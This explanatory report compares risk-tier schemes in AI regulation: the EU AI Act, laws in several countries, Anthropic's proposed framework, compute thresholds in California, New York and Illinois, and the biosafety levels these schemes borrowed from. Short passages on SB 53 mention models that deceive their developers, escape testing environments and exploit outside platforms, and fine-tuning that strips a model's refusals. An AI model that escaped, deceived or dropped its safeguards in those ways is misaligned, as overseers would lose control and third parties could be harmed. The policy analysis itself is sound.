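Christakis and Karathanasis report that their research group disagreed about where to place general-purpose models with systemic risk in the pyramid. Some members wanted a new layer above high risk, in a more alarming colour, because a failure could spread through many sectors at once. Christakis and Karathanasis put the layer below high risk, arguing that systemic risks might never materialise and that the Act requires a conformity assessment before sale for high-risk systems but not for models. They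 also made the layer thin. Probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini qualified in early 2024, and a full-width layer would have suggested that there were more such models than high-risk systems.

The argument about duties is sound, but the one about likelihood is weaker. A recruitment system is classed as high-risk even though it, too, might never harm anyone, and an unlikely harm can be the greater risk if it is severe enough. Systemic risk belongs above high risk if height means the worst possible outcome, but below it if height means the strictness of the rules. The pyramid uses height for both, so neither position is right.

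European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) avoids the problem by describing two schemes in the Act, one that regulates systems by their risks and one that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities. A diagram based on this description would put the models beside the pyramid. It would also make the recruitment example easier to follow, because the duties attached to the model stay the same whichever layer the chatbot is in.

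### The argument over fixed lists

Novelli and colleagues, writing about the draft AI Act, argued that categories based on broad fields of application could give a badly wrong estimate of a particular system's danger. They proposed judging each system in realistic scenarios, using a method adapted from climate change research. It considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what people do in response. The same system could then be minimal-risk in one scenario and high-risk in another.

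Critics also object that the categories are closed. A program that finds duplicate applications may be on the high-risk list because of the area it is used in, and its provider then has to justify an exemption. A health app that isn't legally a medical device can escape the high-risk rules even if its bad advice could hurt someone. The Act's full risk management duty applies only to systems already in the high-risk class, so it doesn't help identify dangerous systems outside that class. *Risk-Based Approach* adds that several systems that each pose little risk could be dangerous together. The Commission's rule about linked parts covers this only when the parts serve a purpose on the list.

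The lists rest on little evidence. In its impact assessment, the Commission admitted that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation. Parliament and the EU's governments then negotiated additions with little published justification. The Act does set criteria for later changes, including the severity of the harm and how easily people can avoid it, but lawmakers never showed how the original eight areas met them. The lists may still be sensible, since mistakes in hiring, asylum and policing matter. But the boundary between the orange layer and the ones below is largely a political compromise rather than a measurement of risk.

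The main defence of fixed lists is legal certainty. A company can consult a list before it starts building, and a use that is high-risk in Portugal is also high-risk in Poland. The Commission adds that naming specific uses spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. A scenario method would be more accurate if applied carefully, but two honest companies could reach different answers about identical systems, and a dishonest one could choose its scenarios to get the answer it wanted. A regulator would then have to challenge the whole analysis, whereas under the Act it can start by comparing the product's stated purpose with the list.

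The lists are hard to apply, which weakens this defence. Although its staff knew the draft Act well, appliedAI could not classify 40 per cent of its sample. The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it released a draft for consultation only in May. The draft's section on Annex III is nearly 150 pages long, with about nine pages on recruitment.

Fixed lists are also slow to change. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a ninth area would require a new law, as banning nudification apps did. Lawmakers used the Omnibus to address this harm, which the original text had missed, but people had been making nudified images for years before the ban took effect.

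A list with exemptions seems a reasonable starting point for a law that thousands of companies have to apply, many of them without a specialist in AI risk. But the exemptions that correct an overbroad list also let the provider decide whether its system belongs in the class, and the provider has the most to gain from leaving it. Much therefore depends on whether authorities read the assessments that providers must keep on file.

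## How tiers spread to other governments and what readers took from them

Lawmakers outside Europe have taken up the idea of sorting AI by risk, usually without copying the whole European system. South Korea and Vietnam have AI laws in force, Brazil's Senate has approved a bill, and a Canadian bill lapsed. All four texts set stricter rules for a class called "high-risk" or "high-impact", but their other classes differ.

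| Law or bill | Status | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines on hold | Generative, high-impact and high-performance AI, in no order |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 | High, medium and low risk |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024, still in the lower house in October 2026 | Excessive, high and low risk |
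| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | High-impact systems and other regulated activities |

### Three tiers in Vietnam and three in Brazil

Vietnam's law comes closest to an acknowledged copy of the EU AI Act. Many of its concepts come straight from that act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's summary. A system's class depends on its impact on human rights, safety, security and the public interest, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025). A separate article prohibits things that people do with AI, such as making harmful deepfakes or exploiting vulnerable groups, so the law has no top class of forbidden systems.

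Brazil's bill does have a banned tier. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, analysed the text that was about to go to the full Senate. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped to draft the bill and supports it. "Excessive" risk means a ban, "high" risk brings extra duties, and "low" risk brings few. Someone who knew only that both countries had three tiers might wrongly match them in order. Vietnam's top tier, which is legal with conditions, corresponds to Brazil's second tier, because Brazil's top tier would be illegal.

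Vietnam put its tier names into law before it settled the details. Providers have to classify their own systems before deployment, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. But after the law took effect, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins still described both the implementing decree and the prime minister's list of high-risk systems as drafts. The EU, by contrast, has finished its list of high-risk systems, but the duties for those systems haven't started.

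Brazil's bill copies more of the EU Act's substance and adds provisions of its own. Like the European list, its high-risk list includes hiring, education, essential services and migration. It also names self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU mostly handles through product law. The bill would ban autonomous weapons, while the EU Act doesn't cover military AI. People affected by a high-risk system would have the right to get an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. Even at the low level, people would have rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination.

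The bill also gives authorities more room to change the list. They could identify new high-risk uses by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas the European Commission can add uses only within eight fixed areas. Zanatta and Rielli report pressure to weaken this provision, but it survived in the version they analysed.

The duties attached to Brazil's "high risk" tier changed while its name stayed the same, so a reader who followed only the tier names would have missed the change. On 28 November 2024 the senator in charge of the text, Eduardo Gomes, published a version with lighter obligations for high-risk activities. At the request of the national industry confederation, he removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in writing impact reports.

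The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, but it has since stalled in the lower house. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that leaders there planned a vote for 27 May 2026, then postponed it repeatedly because of political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

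Meanwhile, Brazilian regulators have written rules for their own sectors. Since 26 August 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine has barred AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient. A clinic in São Paulo therefore has binding duties about AI that do not come from the bill's tiers.

### South Korea's overlapping classes

The classes in South Korea's AI Basic Act don't form a scale, though the Act is often grouped with the tiered laws. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks: transparency duties for generative AI, safety duties for the most advanced models, and both transparency and broader governance duties for high-impact AI, which operates in sensitive fields.

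The three tracks concern what a system produces, how powerful its model is and where people use it. A chatbot that runs on a very large model and screens job applicants could plausibly fall under all three. The tracks are not ranked, so "high-impact" does not outrank "high-performance", although both sound like a top tier. The design avoids one fault of the European pyramid, which shows overlapping classes as separate layers.

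The law's enforcement is weaker than its wording suggests. The US International Trade Administration reports that the science ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. Officials may extend this grace period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The fines are also small, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to Park (2026).

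IAPP's opinion piece *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government used its implementing decree to delay the law's consequences and shrink its reach. It quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is a hostile reading of what the ministry presents as help for businesses during the first year, but a company that ignores the high-impact rules in December 2026 does face little risk of a fine unless somebody gets hurt.

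### Canada's bill and the scheme that outlived it

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes general requirements for all "regulated activities" and stricter ones for "high-impact" systems, which makes two classes. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so these requirements never took effect.

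Canada still has an older tiered scheme, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for the federal government's own systems. It dates from 2019, two years before the EU's draft law, so not every tiered AI scheme was modelled on the EU's pyramid. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The directive is one of the few AI schemes that base their levels on a numerical score. An official can look up the score to see whether a system only just reached Level III, which nobody can do for "high-risk" systems in Brazil or Vietnam. However, the department that wants to use the system supplies the answers, so the score is reliable only if the department answers candidly.

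### Why the names travel

In 2024 Ebers called risk-based regulation the dominant strategy for governing AI worldwide. His survey includes the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, whose signatories included the United States, China and the EU. The declaration invites countries to consider classifying risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The survey also includes a Council of Europe treaty that requires governments to identify, assess and reduce risks but does not set up tiers. Ebers found that lawmakers meant significantly different things by a risk-based approach, so a law described as "risk-based" may not have tiers.

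Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications such as the international list of diseases, helps to explain how one term can cover so much. They use the idea of a "boundary object", something stable enough for several groups to recognise but loose enough for each to adapt to its own needs. "High-risk AI" fits this description well, since a Brazilian senator and a Vietnamese minister can both use the term but attach different lists and duties to it.

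Bowker and Star also warned that people tend to forget the choices behind a category once it becomes routine. The eight areas on the EU's list came out of political negotiation, with little published evidence. When another country adopts similar areas, they can look like an international finding about where AI is dangerous.

Scholars of regulation offer a more practical explanation. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin's *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010) discusses agencies that rank risks to decide where to spend their effort. An agency that can't inspect everyone needs a defensible reason for leaving some firms alone, and a ranking can serve as that reason. Black and Baldwin argued that an agency also has to respond to how firms behave, to the institutions around it and to evidence about the agency's own performance. A legislature that copies another country's tiers doesn't also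 get that country's inspectors or their experience.

Tiers also help bills win votes. Zanatta and Rielli recall that in 2021 and 2022 much of Brazil's private sector wanted a law of general principles without risk regulation. Zanatta and Rielli argued that such a law would be ineffective without specific rules for excessive and high risks, and they add that risk rules can be lighter for small and innovative businesses. Supporters of a tiered bill can tell one audience that it is strict and another that it is restrained, as the European Commission did with its narrow red layer and wide green layer.

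Ebers, whose paper had support from a technology industry association, argued that the AI Act would not and should not produce a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the standard elsewhere. Vietnam's law, passed the following year, is some evidence against that prediction. South Korea and Brazil fit the prediction better, because they kept the European idea of special duties for sensitive uses but changed much of the rest.

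### What companies and reporters made of them

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiments testing what people think an AI tier means when they are shown one, or any studies asking legislators or officials to explain the tiers they vote on or enforce. The direct evidence consists of surveys about readiness, accounts from companies and scattered examples from the press.

In late 2025 Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports startups, surveyed 101 South Korean AI startups about the coming law. The Asia Business Daily reported that only two companies (2 per cent) had a plan and were preparing. Another 48.5 per cent knew of the law but weren't ready, and 48.5 per cent didn't know the details and weren't prepared.

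The survey measured preparation rather than comprehension. A founder could understand "high-impact" and still have no plan, perhaps because the ministry had already promised a grace period. Startups that wanted a lighter law also had a reason to report being unready. Newspapers also reported the result slightly differently. The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) described the companies that didn't know the details as "unfamiliar with the law", which is a stronger claim.

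The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* addresses more directly how companies read the classes. It reports that startups without in-house lawyers were going to law firms for advice. This is anecdotal, but the ministry responded by publishing guidelines on what counts as high-impact and opening a help desk, which suggests that the confusion was real. The German initiative appliedAI had trouble classifying systems under the draft EU law, and this is firmer evidence that the difficulty lies partly in the rules.

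Two accounts of Brazil's bill differ on the number of tiers. Zanatta and Rielli, writing days before the Senate vote, describe three: excessive, high and low risk. Vilela, reporting in the Brazilian press after the vote, lists four, with "medium" between high and low. A late change to the text could explain the difference. But many readers expect an evenly spaced scale with a middle step, and a reporter could easily add one. A single article can't show how often that happens, and no one seems to have measured it systematically across press coverage.

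The general experiments on labels and the survey of driving levels make it likely that people misread AI tiers too, but the participants judged things like lines, temperatures and cars. Those studies don't show whether a member of parliament takes "high-risk" to mean that a system is banned, or that an inspector has approved it.

Governments have already passed laws that depend on how officials understand tier labels, and researchers could test that understanding without much difficulty. They could describe the same recruitment program to several hundred officials, telling half that the law calls it "high-risk" and giving the other half a short list of the provider's duties. Both groups would then say whether the program is legal, who has checked it and how dangerous it is compared with a chatbot in a lower tier.

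### Anthropic's "regulatory ladder"

Companies have also proposed tiers to lawmakers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk increases. It set a deadline of 1 July in an early version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. There it wrote that the most advanced models of the day needed transparency and basic oversight, while more capable ones would need tougher outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government involvement. At the highest level, the rules might resemble those for nuclear energy or finance.

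Anthropic (2026) did publish a proposal on time, in June, but its *Advanced AI Framework* has no named levels and doesn't use the word "ladder". A developer is either covered or not, depending on the computing power used to train its models and on its AI revenue or research spending. Every covered developer would have the same basic duties. It would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

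A few parts of the framework still scale with risk. Security would have to match the consequences of a theft, and penalties would rise with repeated violations. Anthropic also suggests that governments could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit it as models improve. But the framework doesn't specify which capability would trigger stricter rules, or what the nuclear-style rules would contain. Anthropic nevertheless counted the goal as fulfilled on 8 July.

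The framework Anthropic published looks more like one of the middle tiers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and called for legal power to block dangerous deployments. In its February sketch, the company had treated transparency and basic oversight as enough for current models. The framework gives legislators usable duties for today but no advance notice of the next step, although giving that notice is one of the main purposes of a tiered scheme.

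Anthropic hasn't explained why it dropped the tiers. One possible reason is in its February announcement, where the company admitted that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". If its specialists could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, a government agency would probably have had the same trouble with a threshold set by law.

The framework relies on a judgment of residual risk instead. One of its options would let an agency act when a developer's or evaluator's assessment finds that models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. But "significant" is no clearer a standard for lawmakers than a capability threshold would be.

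In October Anthropic added two more policy goals to its roadmap. The first is a proposal for giving independent evaluators deeper access to companies, due on 15 December 2026. The second is a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development, due a month later, though Anthropic may instead publish its reasons for not making one.

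## Training compute as a legal threshold

Anthropic's framework would cover developers that exceed set amounts of computing power and money, and existing laws already use similar thresholds. The EU AI Act has one at 10^25 operations of training compute, and California has one at 10^26. These numbers are exact, unlike terms such as "high-risk" or "meaningful help", but they don't measure danger directly.

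### Estimating the number

A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter, the numbers that training adjusts. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. The usual estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

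Meta published both figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold but 38 per cent of the Californian one. A model of the same size would cross the European threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion.

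Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.7 × 10^24 operations. An outsider who counted all the parameters would get 9.4 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

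The formula also leaves out the operations used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training favours the successful attempts. Companies seldom publish how many operations they used for this.

### The European presumption

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the high-impact condition or the provider learns that it will.

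A provider can contest the presumption when it sends that notification, but it has to show that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, only if it has new reasons.

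So a provider whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold has to argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, and the Commission can accept that argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without waiting for a new law.

### Two lines in California

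California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

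| Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 operations, or designation | Notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |
| California: more than 10^26 operations | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
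| California: more than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | All the duties in the row above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, publish summaries of risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

The "basic facts" in California are the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of these facts is about the model's dangers. A company that trains one of the world's largest models but earns less than $500 million doesn't have to publish any assessment of what the model could do.

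Large developers must disclose much more, in frameworks that cover ten topics, including how they set capability thresholds, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It sets no safety standard for the model to meet. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

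The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A critical safety incident must involve death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have nothing to report if a model escapes a test environment but hurts nobody. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms, and recommends wider reporting.

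The revenue threshold protects small companies, but it is based on sales rather than resources. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product yet doesn't count as a large frontier developer. A company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $3 billion in one year doesn't count until the following January. According to the California State Assembly (2025), late amendments raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for audits.

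### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that all three states require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws differ in how quickly developers must report incidents and how compliance is checked.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a 10^26 threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. California allows 15 days to report an incident, unless it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

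Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Until then, a company classed as a "large frontier developer" in any of the three states has to describe its precautions, but the label doesn't show that an auditor has checked them.

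### Advanced models below the line

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high.

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so Kaplan's figure would mean little for the law if it covered only the first stage of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes the later stages. Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under the law's method of counting.

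Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because it needs only one model above the compute threshold, and "most" implies that some of its models exceeded it. Someone replying to backslashN's post guessed that these included the Mythos and Fable models. But the company's status doesn't bring its smaller models under the law, because nearly every duty in SB 53 applies only to frontier models.

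SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases a Claude model below the compute threshold, or to apply its published framework to that model. If the model caused a disaster, the law would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. Anthropic's own safety policy may still cover the model, but that is a voluntary commitment of the kind SB 53 was meant to make mandatory.

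A company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would fall outside the California law, regardless of the models' capabilities or the company's revenue. California has no equivalent to the European power of designation. The legislature foresaw that the law might one day miss dangerous models, but it expected these to come from smaller companies or from "behind the frontier". Kaplan's disclosure, however, concerns frontier models at a leading company.

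The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, so it presumes that a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 has systemic risk. A Claude model trained with less than 10^25 would still meet the Act's definition if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, because the threshold only creates a presumption. Anthropic would then have to notify the Commission, although there would be more room to argue over whether the model qualified.

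### Fine-tuning and copies

Because later training counts, a model can cross California's threshold without being retrained from scratch. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before release. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, so the law does not cover the model. Six months later, the developer improves it with another 10^25 operations. Although this update is smaller than the earlier round of reinforcement learning, it brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the updated version is a frontier model and needs a transparency report.

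The law is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 to adapt it. The result is a frontier model because the original training run counts toward the threshold. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross that threshold, and the start-up has used far less. The more likely reading is that the start-up has no duties under SB 53, even if its changes stopped the model from refusing dangerous requests.

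The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include a rule of thumb for this case. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. The start-up would use far less than that.

The two laws also differ in which operations count. The AI Act's recitals include those used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. If a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and another 3 × 10^24 to produce its training text, its total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the AI Act's threshold. Neither text clearly counts the operations used to train a larger model that generated the data, so a small model can learn a good deal from a large one's answers and still have a low total.

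### How quickly a fixed number ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Kaplan wrote that this algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes one way to measure it. The method combines models' scores over time with estimates of their training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. If public estimates of recent models' training compute are too high, as Kaplan reports for Claude, this method would overstate compute's contribution.

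*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability can fall from California's threshold of 10^26 operations to Europe's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. For example, by December 2026 a developer could have used about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to match a 10^26 model from September 2025, the month SB 53 became law.

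The sixfold rate is an average, and the compute needed for some abilities may fall much more slowly. But even if it fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about two years, less time than the EU took to turn its draft AI Act into law.

A compute threshold can still help identify the very largest projects as training becomes more efficient. Companies can spend their savings on even larger runs, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a model doesn't have to be among the largest to be dangerous. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2025, a model with the same ability is just as dangerous in 2027, when training it costs a small fraction as much.

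Some people think the existing thresholds are too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October to a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he expected the bill to affect start-ups far from the frontier. On 30 November he said the leading models were at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

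Four days later, Kaplan's post showed that most of one leading company's models had used less than a tenth of that. A threshold of 10^27 operations would have missed all of them, including the ones that advanced the frontier.

Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. But a low compute threshold doesn't have to be expensive for them. California already has a second threshold, based on revenue, and a developer below it mostly has to publish a page of basic facts.

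### What compute is good for

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can tell before training begins whether a model will cross it, because the developer has to plan a large run and reserve the chips in advance. A test of dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test, and its result may depend on how hard the testers try. Counting operations is also inexpensive, and two honest engineers with the same records should get nearly the same total.

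California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, how simple it is to determine this, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third. Outsiders had been overestimating Claude's compute, for example, and learned of the mistake from Anthropic. Journalists and rivals can't check the figure themselves, though an inspector with access to the company's records could.

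These strengths make compute useful as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The filter can catch some harmless models if they are easy to exempt afterwards, but it shouldn't miss many dangerous ones. The European scheme works roughly this way, with a low threshold, a process for contesting a model's classification, and a power to add models that fall below the threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 is ten times higher, and there is no further review, so compute alone determines which models are covered. The state's Department of Technology can recommend a different number, but only the legislature can adopt one.

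GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats which companies to cover as a still-open question. It describes this as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### Other places to draw the line

The experts who advised California before SB 53 wanted a more flexible test than a fixed numerical threshold. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises their argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that fixed thresholds can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones. The law firm describes an approach based on a model's abilities, who has access to it, where people use it and how well it withstands attack. Under it, a small model that helped to design malware would get scrutiny, while a large one that only analysed business data might not.

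A legal threshold based on test results would track danger more closely than one based on training compute, but someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law required testing. A developer that didn't want to know the results could skip the tests. A compute threshold could solve this problem by determining who must run the tests, and the results could then determine which further requirements apply.

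Spending is another possible trigger. Anthropic's framework counts research spending as well as revenue, which would cover the laboratory with $5 billion and no sales. A spending test would also be harder to escape by using compute more efficiently, because a company that needs less compute for each model still has to pay researchers and run experiments. But the test applies to companies rather than models, so a law would still need a way to decide which of a company's models to examine.

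OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A better algorithm lowers the loss without adding compute, so these limits would reflect progress that a count of operations does not.

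Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that Kaplan describes as teaching models to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities when released. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but says loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete scheme would have to make up for them.

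The Governor of California's November recommendations include a trigger that doesn't depend on size. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That rule would apply to what a company does with its models, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently. To enforce it, regulators would have to examine a company's internal work and decide how much human input is enough for the rule not to apply.

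## Biosafety levels, the laboratory scheme that AI companies borrowed

The four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4) describe how strictly a laboratory contains its microbes. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on them in 2023. The rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have long depended on both the organism and what people do with it.

A biosafety level measures how much protection a laboratory provides, though people can easily mistake it for a measure of danger. Staff in a BSL-4 laboratory could work with a harmless microbe, and they would be safer there than in a laboratory at a lower level.

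### What each level requires

Two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), published the standard American description of the levels in 1984. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) reprints it, and the table below condenses its requirements. A safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne microbes away from the person using it.

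| Level | Practices | Equipment | Building | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Basic hygiene and a supervising scientist | Nothing special | Ordinary room with a sink | A class studying *Bacillus subtilis*, a normally harmless bacterium |
| BSL-2 | Training in handling pathogens, limited access | Safety cabinets for work likely to put microbes in the air | Ordinary laboratory with a steriliser for waste | A hospital laboratory testing samples for salmonella |
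| BSL-3 | Strictly controlled access | Safety cabinets or similar protection for all infectious material | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward | Research on tuberculosis bacteria |
| BSL-4 | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Gas-tight cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with airlocks | Research on Lassa fever virus |

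The current edition dates from 2020 and keeps the four levels. ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, says in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) that each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

The steps between biosafety levels are uneven, like those between the levels of driving automation. The 1984 manual describes only three kinds of building for the four levels, because BSL-1 and BSL-2 share the "basic laboratory". A school could move from BSL-1 to BSL-2 mostly by training its staff and buying some equipment, but moving to BSL-3 usually requires construction work.

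A laboratory's practices, equipment and building don't always belong to the same biosafety level. The 1984 manual acknowledged that many existing laboratories lacked some features of a BSL-3 building. It let a laboratory's director approve routine BSL-3 work in a BSL-2 building if the staff strictly followed the other BSL-3 rules.

### From lists of microbes to a manual

Biosafety levels grew out of separate efforts to rank natural pathogens and to control genetic engineering. In 1965 Allen and colleagues graded pathogens from A to H by hazard and laboratories from 1 to 3 by containment, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026). From 1969 a US government booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, sorted infectious agents into four classes.

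Genetic engineering raised a harder problem in the early 1970s, because scientists wanted to make organisms that had never existed. Many of them were biochemists with less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists had. Researchers called for a voluntary pause on some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, one principle they adopted there was that the effectiveness of containment "should match the estimated risk as closely as possible".

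NIH set up an advisory committee on the subject in 1974, and the committee published guidelines in 1976. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the guidelines required institutions with NIH funding to create biosafety committees to oversee the experiments. The guidelines also came to define four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4.

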